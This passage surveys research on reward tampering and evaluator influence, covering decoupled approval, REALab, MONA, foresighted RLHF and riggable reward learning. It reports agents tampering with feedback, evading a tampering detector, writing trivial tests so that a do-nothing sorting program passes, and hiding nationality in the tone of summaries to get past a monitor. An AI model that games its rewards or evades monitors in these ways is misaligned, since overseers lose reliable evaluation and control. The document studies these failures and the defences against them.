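| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

The average update is −0.25, exactly what honest scores would give, so tampering becomes less likely. But single updates still range from −5.5 to +5. Decoupling removes the bias, but the agent needs many samples to average out the noise.

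Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled agent favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 95 of the runs, and the ordinary approval agent did so in none. They then generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%. A Q-learning version of the decoupled agent also needs a correction to its step sizes.

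Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a related design for question-answering systems in 2017, the *counterfactual oracle*. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, training uses only answers that the human supervisor never sees. For example, if people read a system's forecasts of bank failures, the system could make one come true by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. If training scores only the forecasts that nobody reads, the system gains nothing by causing a panic. The approach suits questions that later events settle, because the answer has to be scored without anyone reading it first.

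### Apples and movable blocks

In 2020, almost nobody had tested whether neural networks would tamper with their rewards if they could. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) introduced a platform for such tests. The platform simulates three-dimensional rooms and stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent changes its score when it pushes, carries or throws a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, but moving the other corrupts every score from then on.

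Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the score the feedback program sent.

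The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. The network estimated how much better each action was than the average action, counting all future apples. The scores included no explicit penalty for tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, long horizon | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
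| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupling with policy gradients reached the same rate and nearly the same return. Each figure averages two training runs, or *seeds*, and 5,000 test episodes per agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three seeds. The gap between 18% and 6% is therefore larger than the observed variation, though two runs give only a rough estimate of it.

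Most of the reduction in tampering came with the switch to short-horizon approval, before decoupling was added. The standard agent used Q-learning, so the Q-learning rows give the fairest comparison. In those rows, tampering fell from 78% to 26% with short-horizon approval, and then to 12% with decoupling. But the switch to short-horizon approval changes two things at once, because the agent optimises over a shorter horizon and learns from approval instead of rewards.

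The plain approval agent gathered apples until its route brought it near a block, then threw the block to raise its score and went back to the apples. It never went out of its way to reach a block. This suggests that a short horizon removes the reason to seek out a chance to tamper, but not the reason to take a chance that is already there. The decoupled agent mostly ignored the blocks it passed, which suggests that decoupling removes the second reason too.

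How much decoupling adds therefore depends on the task. In another apple task, the supervisor had itself learned to avoid tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3%. Decoupling should matter more when a single action can do a lot. For example, an instruction that sets another program running for an hour could contain a whole tampering scheme, and optimising one action at a time would not prevent it.

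Uesato and colleagues trained their tampering detector on labelled examples, and it caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. Adding the detector to the agent with secure rewards, which had no reason to evade it, reduced tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with training that does not reward undetected tampering.

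*REALab* argues that avoiding tampering on its platform is no harder than in the real world, and it may well be easier. The paper acknowledges that blocks allow only a small range of tampering and are less closely tied to the agent's task than people are in real life. An agent can collect apples without affecting its feedback, whereas an assistant affects its user with every reply.

### What decoupling requires of the supervisor

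Decoupled approval requires a supervisor who knows the environment well enough that always taking the most approved action would also bring the most reward in the long run. In the experiments, a trained network with access to the true rewards gave the approval, so the results don't show how well people would do. People would find it hard to judge a robot's individual motor commands, for example. Decoupling makes judging harder still, because the supervisor has to imagine where an action would have led when the agent took a different one.

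The method's other assumption is that corruption raises all scores equally. This assumption fails when an action raises the scores only of queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call these "self-aggrandizing actions".

In the example with two actions, suppose that tampering still adds 10, but only when the supervisor is judging the tampering action. When the agent tampers and the supervisor judges honesty, the score is now 1 instead of 11, so the large negative update that balanced the +5 disappears. The average change becomes +1, and training makes tampering more likely despite the decoupling.

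The result depends on how often the policy already tampers. If it tampers with probability $p$, the average update is $p(1-p)(10p-1)$, so it learns to tamper less when $p$ is below 0.1 and more when $p$ is above 0.1. Without decoupling, the update is $9p(1-p)$, which favours tampering at any $p$ between 0 and 1. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that decoupling can protect an agent in this way when self-aggrandising actions are rare. They also point out that the *REALab* rooms don't satisfy the assumption of equal offsets.

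The assumption seems least plausible for influence on people. A joke that puts a rater in a good mood may raise every mark that follows, and decoupling would cancel that effect. Flattery that makes the rater more fond of flattery raises the marks for flattering answers in particular, which decoupling would not cancel. Most persuasion changes someone's opinion about something specific, so decoupling probably protects a sensor better than it protects a person's judgement.

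### Replacing the agent's foresight with the overseer's

Farquhar and colleagues keep the short horizon in *MONA* but do not decouple the judged action from the action taken. Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high total score by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A MONA agent chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The causal influence diagram then has no path from the action through later states to the score, so the agent has no incentive to control those states.

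An agent that optimises over a short horizon can still be competent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the future reward an optimal policy would expect, the MONA agent is itself optimal. If $r^A$ equals the future reward a human expert would expect from carrying on alone, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice, the agent's loss in performance depends on what the overseer fails to foresee.

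The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same step-by-step scores and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote part of its own evaluator. It received a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to solve the problem. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list.

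Across ten seeds each, the MONA agents earned less training reward than the ordinary agents but did better on separate tests that neither had written. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers gave training something to improve by telling the model it was a "bad programmer", which made the starting point artificial.

In the loan environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

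The MONA agents reached about 0.4, and the ordinary agents exceeded that. Neither group triggered the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary agents had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not. These results held across five seeds. The ordinary agents evaded the monitor without changing it, so this result concerns hidden strategies more than influence on an evaluator.

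The monitor's penalty did not teach the agents to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and so never learned to mention it openly.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one to fifty. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the intended task, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent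 needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with heavy noise, at some horizons it performed well without blocking the camera.

A cautious training method can look safe merely because the agent never discovers the hack. To check for this, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking it and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as when trained from scratch.

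### What approval may look at, and what it costs

The overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible, not how well it worked. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's estimate by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and observing the result, and the hacking came back. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy decided by nationality. Because the copy was frozen, the agent could not coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the copy's decisions.

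Farquhar and colleagues describe several compromises between purely forecasting an outcome and observing it, ranked roughly by safety. Overseers could approve only actions that fit a plan they could complete themselves, which is very safe but very restrictive. They could estimate an action's value assuming the agent will carry on, as in the main experiments. They could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, but a trader who spotted the coded summaries would correctly predict a high reward and bet accordingly, without mentioning the code. If overseers wait for the final reward and pass it back to the agent, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

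Restricting approval in this way makes agents less capable. In the second game of their 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer cannot always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that current systems did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

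MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the agent could have read its tests and written a program that returned the expected answers without computing them. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example. Designers can choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but nobody knows how small those steps must be for a very capable system.

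All the successful Camera Dropbox results used approval that the researchers had calculated from a known good policy, with or without added noise. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the released code and tried learned approval. Heath also checked the published figures against the original result files, without rerunning the training, and confirmed that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%.

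For the new experiments, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance mainly to short training, since his agents trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little opportunity to discover the hack, so these runs are weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

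## The case for foresight: myopic updates and alignment collapse

In iterated RLHF, the evaluator changes even if the policy gains nothing by changing it. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring these changes leads to alignment collapse, because a myopic policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates and retraining doesn't correct this.

### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

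Gauthier and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. For example, a supermarket might set its prices first, knowing that the corner shop will then set its own. The supermarket does best if it works out the shop's response before it commits.

In iterated RLHF the policy is the leader, because its parameters $\theta$ determine which answers the raters see. The reward model is the follower. Developers fit its parameters $\phi$ to the labels on those answers by minimising a loss $L(\theta,\phi)$, which is the reward model's average error plus a term that discourages extreme parameters. The fitted parameters are $\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$, and the foresighted objective is

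$$F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

This is the value of $J$ after the developers refit $\phi$ to the policy's new answers. A myopic update ignores this refitting.

This description fits best when developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates. Whether the policy or the reward model moves first is partly a modelling choice. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues derived a similar gradient with the order reversed, so that the reward model moved first.

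A training method can have this nested form and still be myopic. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) retrains an evaluator alongside the policy because answers become closer in quality and harder to rank as they improve. It formulates this as a two-level problem, but the evaluator in each round responds to the policy from the previous round. The evaluator is held fixed while the new policy trains, and no gradient passes through it.

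### Deriving the steering term

The chain rule splits the gradient of $F$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Standard RLHF algorithms compute the ordinary policy gradient and drop the *steering term*, the part that passes through the reward model's response. To calculate the steering term, one needs to know how the fitted parameters move when the policy changes. Since $\phi^*$ minimises the loss, $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

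$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L.$$

Here $H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. New data moves the parameters far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply.

This formula becomes easier to read with *influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics. An influence function tells how the fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with loss $\ell$ on that example alone, it is

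$$\mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

Gauthier and colleagues show that the policy's effect on the reward model is an average of these influences. Each answer's influence counts in proportion to how much a change in $\theta$ makes that answer more likely:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal I(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

With this substitution, the steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient. A foresighted update is therefore a standard update, KL penalty included, with a different reward:

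$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle,\qquad \bar g=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\phi r_{\phi}(x,y)\big].$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in the reward model's parameter space that most increases the average score of the policy's answers. An answer gets a bonus if training on it moves the reward model in that direction, and a deduction if it moves the reward model the other way. The case for foresight rests on the deductions, although the bonus could in principle reward a policy for making its evaluator more generous.

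Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 8 and accurate raters would give it 3. Retraining on that answer will lower its score, along with the scores of similar answers. The myopic update uses the score of 8 as it is, while the foresighted update subtracts an amount that reflects the coming drop. An answer that the reward model underrates gets a bonus, because retraining will raise its score.

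The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex in $\phi$, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Without this, the reward model may have several best responses, and $H$ may have no inverse. Neural network losses rarely have this shape. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature at 81 checkpoints in a small neural-network run and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them.

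They also compared the correction computed with $H^{-1}$ to one that leaves out $H$ and takes less compute. The resulting gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means that they point the same way, so the version without $H$ approximated the formula well in that run. The comparison doesn't show that the formula predicts what retraining would do when the formula's main assumption is false.

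### How a myopic policy comes to rest in the wrong place

Gauthier and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the reward model's score into true quality and error, $r_\phi=U+\epsilon_\phi$. An update that raises the score raises some mixture of the two, and the optimiser cannot separate them. The part of the update that raises $\epsilon_\phi$ moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, especially answers unlike those in its training data.

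The paper gives two accounts of what happens next. In its main argument, retraining on these answers reinforces the errors. In an appendix, retraining may correct each error, but only after the policy has moved on to answers that the reward model has not yet learned to score. The appendix version is more plausible if the labels are accurate, since training on a correct label for an overrated answer lowers its score.

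They have a proof for one simple case. An answer is a vector $y$, and its true quality $U(y)$ has a single peak at some target $y^*$. The reward model is linear, $r_w(y)=w^\top y$. The policy pays a cost of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$, which stands in for the KL penalty. In each round the policy gives exactly the answer that maximises score minus cost, which is $y=w/\beta$. The reward model then takes one small gradient step to reduce its squared error on that answer:

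$$w\;\leftarrow\;(1-\lambda)\,w+\eta\,\big(U(y)-w^\top y\big)\,y,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is a small weight decay. Because $y$ is parallel to $w$, the step lengthens or shortens $w$ but never turns it. The policy can therefore only move along the line on which it started. Let $C$ be the distance along this line at which quality is highest. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a point beyond $C$, where quality is lower than at the best point on the line. Unless the line happens to pass through the target, the best point on the line is itself worse than the target.

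The proof assumes that the learning rate is small and that the policy starts short of its resting point. It also assumes that the reward model underrates the policy's answer at every distance up to $C$, by more than a small margin that depends on the weight decay. This last assumption seems at odds with the explanation that the policy exploits overrated answers.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let $y$ measure how enthusiastic a reply is, and let its true quality be $10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which peaks at 10 when $y=2$. Set $\beta=0.2$ and ignore weight decay. The reward model is a straight line through zero, $wy$, and the policy's reply is $y=5w$. At first the replies are too restrained and the reward model scores them too low, so each round of training raises $w$ and makes the replies more enthusiastic. The increase continues past $y=2$, because the reward model still scores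 that reply too low, and stops at about $y=3.96$, where quality has fallen to 3.1.

At that point the reward model correctly scores the policy's reply at 3.1, but its scores are wrong for replies the policy isn't giving. It would score $y=2$ at 1.6 instead of the correct 10, and its scores keep rising with enthusiasm, so still more enthusiasm looks like an improvement. Only the cost term stops the policy from going further. An audit that checked the reward model's scores on the policy's current replies would find no errors.

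Foresight works very well in this example. If the developers fully refit the reward model to each reply the policy gives, $w$ becomes $U(y)/y$ and the reply's score becomes its true quality. The foresighted objective is then $U(y)-0.1y^2$, which peaks at $y=1.94$, where quality is 9.99. At the myopic resting point the ordinary gradient is zero, but the steering term is about −4.5, which pushes the policy strongly back towards the peak.

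The example is unusually favourable to foresight, because a reward model fitted to only one reply can fit it perfectly. A real reward model covers many thousands of prompts and keeps some errors after refitting. The foresighted policy then maximises its score from the refitted model, errors included. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value of this objective does not imply higher true quality. They argue that reward models are most accurate where they have plenty of data, and that a foresighted policy will stay there because it accounts for its effect on the reward model. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it. Their theorem shows that myopic training can settle at a bad point, but does not compare that point with where a foresighted policy would end up.

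### Three forms of the remedy

*Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO) adds the missing correction, scaled by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the ordinary objective. The exact correction, $\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(x,y)\rangle$, requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters, which is impractical for a large network. It also requires the true utility of each answer, since an answer's influence depends on how wrong its current score is.

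The *relaxed* form makes the calculation affordable by three approximations. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, replaces the average direction $\bar g$ with the gradient of the answer's own score, and uses the current reward model instead of the fully refitted one. What remains is the answer's self-influence, or how much training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. If the reward model trains on squared error, this equals

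$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first factor is how much the reward model overrates the answer. The second is large when small changes in the parameters would change the score a lot.

Gauthier and colleagues also derive a version for reward models that learn from comparisons, where the overrating is the gap $\delta$ between the reward model's probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a reference answer $y'$ and the true probability. If the reward model gives 90% and the true probability is 60%, $\delta$ is 0.3. The relaxed correction still requires knowing the true probability for every answer the policy considers, before any of them goes into training.

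The *lookahead* form removes this requirement by estimating $\delta$ from the reward model's recent history. The algorithm keeps a copy of the reward model from just before its latest update and compares how far each version scores the new answer above the reference answer. If the update shrank this margin, the older version was probably overrating the answer, so the algorithm applies a deduction.

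| Form | How it measures overrating | Practical for large models | Needs the true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Directly, with the inverse Hessian | No | Yes |
| Relaxed | Directly, without the Hessian | Yes | Yes |
| Lookahead | From the change between two versions of the reward model | Yes | No |

In the language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues checked the lookahead estimate against the simulated rater's real preferences. It had the right sign for 92.7% of 3,649 candidate answers, and for 99.6% of those where the error was larger than the median. An earlier version of their paper used a cruder correction that penalised every answer that had a large gradient, whether or not the reward model overrated it.

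### Collapse in two simulations

Gauthier and colleagues' first simulation resembles the case in the proof, with 50 dimensions and a policy that takes small steps instead of jumping to its best answer. The ideal answer is 2 in each of three "signal" coordinates and 0 in the other 47. The reward model starts with a weight of about 1 on each signal coordinate and small random weights on the rest. Over 300 rounds, the myopic policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant coordinates, and true quality fell. The policy with the relaxed correction ended close to the ideal answer.

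This run shows the collapse more convincingly than it shows the remedy. The relaxed correction contains the true utility, so the policy's objective in this simulation is

$$w^\top y-\gamma\,\big(w^\top y-U(y)\big)\lVert y\rVert^2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2,\qquad \gamma=0.1.$$

At the ideal answer, $\lVert y\rVert^2$ is 12, so the objective weights the true utility by 1.2 and the reward model's score by $1-1.2=-0.2$. A policy with such direct access to true quality would probably find the peak without foresight.

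The other simulation uses ten dimensions and a neural-network reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training runs for 4,000 rounds. In each round, the policy takes 15 steps and contributes five new answers, and the reward model trains on the latest 50 answers. Both policies moved towards the ideal answer at first. The myopic policy then drifted away, while the policy with the relaxed correction reached the ideal. This happened across five random seeds. The correction again used the true utility, but the earlier version of the paper reports similar gains in this environment from the cruder correction, which does not use it.

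Gauthier and colleagues then varied the reward model and its data, keeping the policy myopic. Enlarging the two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse. Training the reward model on every answer since the start brought the policy close to the ideal, even with the small network. They also tried keeping only the last 1, 50 or 500 answers, but even 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. At five new answers per round, 500 answers cover only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds.

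Leaving out the steering term doesn't cause collapse by itself. It caused collapse here when the reward model was both too simple to represent true quality and fit without most of the earlier data. The enthusiasm example fails for a similar reason, since a straight line through zero can't peak at 2. Keeping the full history also reduces the policy's influence on its evaluator, because five new answers among thousands of old ones barely change the fit.

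Wolf and colleagues found much the same in language models, using only ordinary myopic updates. They compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data in each round: only the newest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far. Using everything worked best. Pushing the policy far from its starting point drove true quality below zero on their scale after one round, but after four rounds true quality stayed positive under all three methods. Reward models with 160 million parameters also did better than those with 70 million.

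Wolf and colleagues' results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. The best runs reset it to the reference policy every time. When they let it continue from the previous round, as Gauthier and colleagues do, it over-optimised early and never recovered. Average true quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had fresh data. Resetting discards what the policy has learned, but it requires no new mathematics.

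In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the myopic policy is useful to the reward model because, in pursuing high scores, it keeps finding answers that the reward model misjudges and most needs to train on. They prove that, under certain local conditions, the ordinary policy gradient also increases the reward model's training loss, so it acts as a search for hard examples. The result depends heavily on those conditions. One of them is, roughly, that optimising the policy exposes the reward model's errors, which is close to what the proof is meant to establish.

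The method compares each answer's score with the reward model's expected average score for that prompt. It drops the answers that are close to average and trains the reward model to separate the rest more sharply. Mean accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The win rate of policies trained with the improved reward model rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The gains are small, and because the labels come from the reward model itself, no outside information can correct its consistent mistakes.

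Both groups can be right. A policy that searches for errors is helpful when accurate labels follow and the reward model can represent and retain the corrections. Gauthier and colleagues' small network received accurate labels but could neither represent nor retain the corrections.

### A small language model on TruthfulQA

Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, excluding the judging. Training ran for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight candidate answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen words). The algorithm picked the candidate with the highest score, which included the correction in the FPO runs, and trained the policy to make that answer more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the chosen answer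 and a reference answer.

Instead of human raters, the researchers used a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the answer's words. They tested the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which invite a popular misconception. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs without being told which policy had written them.

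| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General ability hardly changed. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

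The relaxed form has a large lead, but the comparison favours it. To compute its correction, the algorithm queried the simulated rater about all eight candidates at every step, while standard training queried it only about the chosen answer. Some of the lead may therefore come from having more labels. A fair test would give standard training the same labels, with no limits on how they are used. With human raters, the relaxed form would need a judgement on every candidate, and reward models are meant to avoid that expense.

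Another difficulty is that the rater was a frozen copy of the starting model and preferred answers that this model found probable, so a correction towards its preferences also keeps the policy close to that model. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect. Including the untrained model in the comparison would help show how much of the gain comes from foresight and how much from the policy changing less.

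The judge's instructions may have mattered too. The judge had to punish confident falsehoods and wordy errors, but its instructions did not mention helpfulness. The relaxed policy sometimes declined to answer. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify a person's DNA, the standard policy correctly replied that none do, while the relaxed policy said it could not provide information. In the earlier version of the paper, a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, also preferred the relaxed form to standard training, but more narrowly, at 56.6%.

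Lookahead is the form developers could use in practice, but its result is weaker. On the 758 questions classed as factual, it beat standard training by 221 to 184, with a one-sided p-value of 0.037 (a two-sided test would give about 0.07). On the 59 adversarial questions it led by 21 to 17, which could easily be chance. All the models come from a single training seed, so the p-values test whether these particular policies differ on questions of this kind, not whether the method would win again if the researchers repeated the training.

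The set-up also meets the theory's assumptions only in part. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, so the score is linear in the trained parameters and the comparison loss is convex. This makes the convexity assumption closer to true than in the simulation. But a single trainable layer gives the reward model little capacity, and the simulations collapsed most badly when capacity was low. The reward model also took only one small step for every step of the policy, so it never came close to the full refit that the leader-follower picture assumes.

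A win rate also doesn't show that standard training collapsed here. Evidence of collapse would be the simulated rater's approval of the myopic policy rising and then falling over successive rounds. The experiment provides stronger evidence that correcting for overrated answers can help a small model than that ignoring the steering term ruins one.

### Training a policy to be easy to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, also pass a gradient through the evaluator's response, for a different purpose. Their evaluator doesn't supply the reward. It predicts how well a policy will perform from a short test, much as a driving examiner judges a learner on a few manoeuvres. The policy trains to perform well and to make this prediction accurate:

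$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb E_s\big[V_\pi(s)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\big(V_\pi(s)-\hat V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the policy's true expected return from state $s$, $\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's prediction, and here $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters. Changing the policy changes its test results, which in turn changes the prediction. The gradient includes this effect by passing through the evaluator's inputs, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' steering term passes through the evaluator's parameters.

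Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, with a frozen evaluator, increasing $\lambda$ can never raise the policy's return and may lower it. In three simple video games the return fell, because the policy could become more predictable only by moving towards behaviour that the evaluator could already predict. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the policy, returns recovered nearly to the level of ordinary training and the predictions stayed accurate. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average prediction error was 4.2, against 5.3 for the best standard method, and the policy's return was 5% higher than with ordinary training. In another task, Ant, one standard method predicted slightly better.

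The evaluator's prediction affects this objective only through its error, so the policy gains nothing from a prediction that is too high. The method can penalise that error because a simulator provides the true return of every attempt, but no true return is available for an assistant's conversations with users.

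## The case for limiting the influence itself

A policy that gains nothing by changing its evaluator can still change it. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted even when the system picked articles at random. A foresighted policy's objective includes the effects of its influence, but nothing in that objective keeps the influence small. Some researchers therefore want to limit the influence directly, either by tying the policy's target to facts it can't alter or by penalising the policy for changing people more than some baseline would.

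### Learning a reward that the agent cannot change

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will adopt whichever career a parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if they end up wanting to be a banker and 1 if they end up wanting to be a doctor.

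Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. It can lead an agent to act against every goal it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, asking the father is better under either one. The child still asks the mother, because a banker's 10 points minus the 1 lost leaves 9, which is more than a doctor's 1.

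Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking more likely, and the process is *unriggable*. But if the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career. If the child knows that the parents would agree, facts outside the child's control determine the career, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.

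To state this exactly, let $h$ be the full history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$, and so produces an average reward function $\bar R(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$. The process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of $\bar R$ is the same for every policy the agent might follow from then on. It is uninfluenceable if

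$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the environments the agent might be in. In that case the environment fixes the reward function, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The terms can confuse, because Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for the weaker condition.

The post *learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, compares unriggability to a rule about evidence. Someone about to look at a coin can expect to become more certain, but can't expect looking to make heads more likely. Turning the coin to heads breaks this rule, and so does the following procedure, which sounds quite reasonable. An AI has to find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It will accept the truthful guard's answer once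 it is 99% sure which guard that is. When it is 98% sure, it expects that answer to be "cake", but death would be easier to deliver. It therefore gains by asking no more questions, or by forcing the guard to say "death".

A system can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin flip, with a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the program has a one-half probability of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. The program still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

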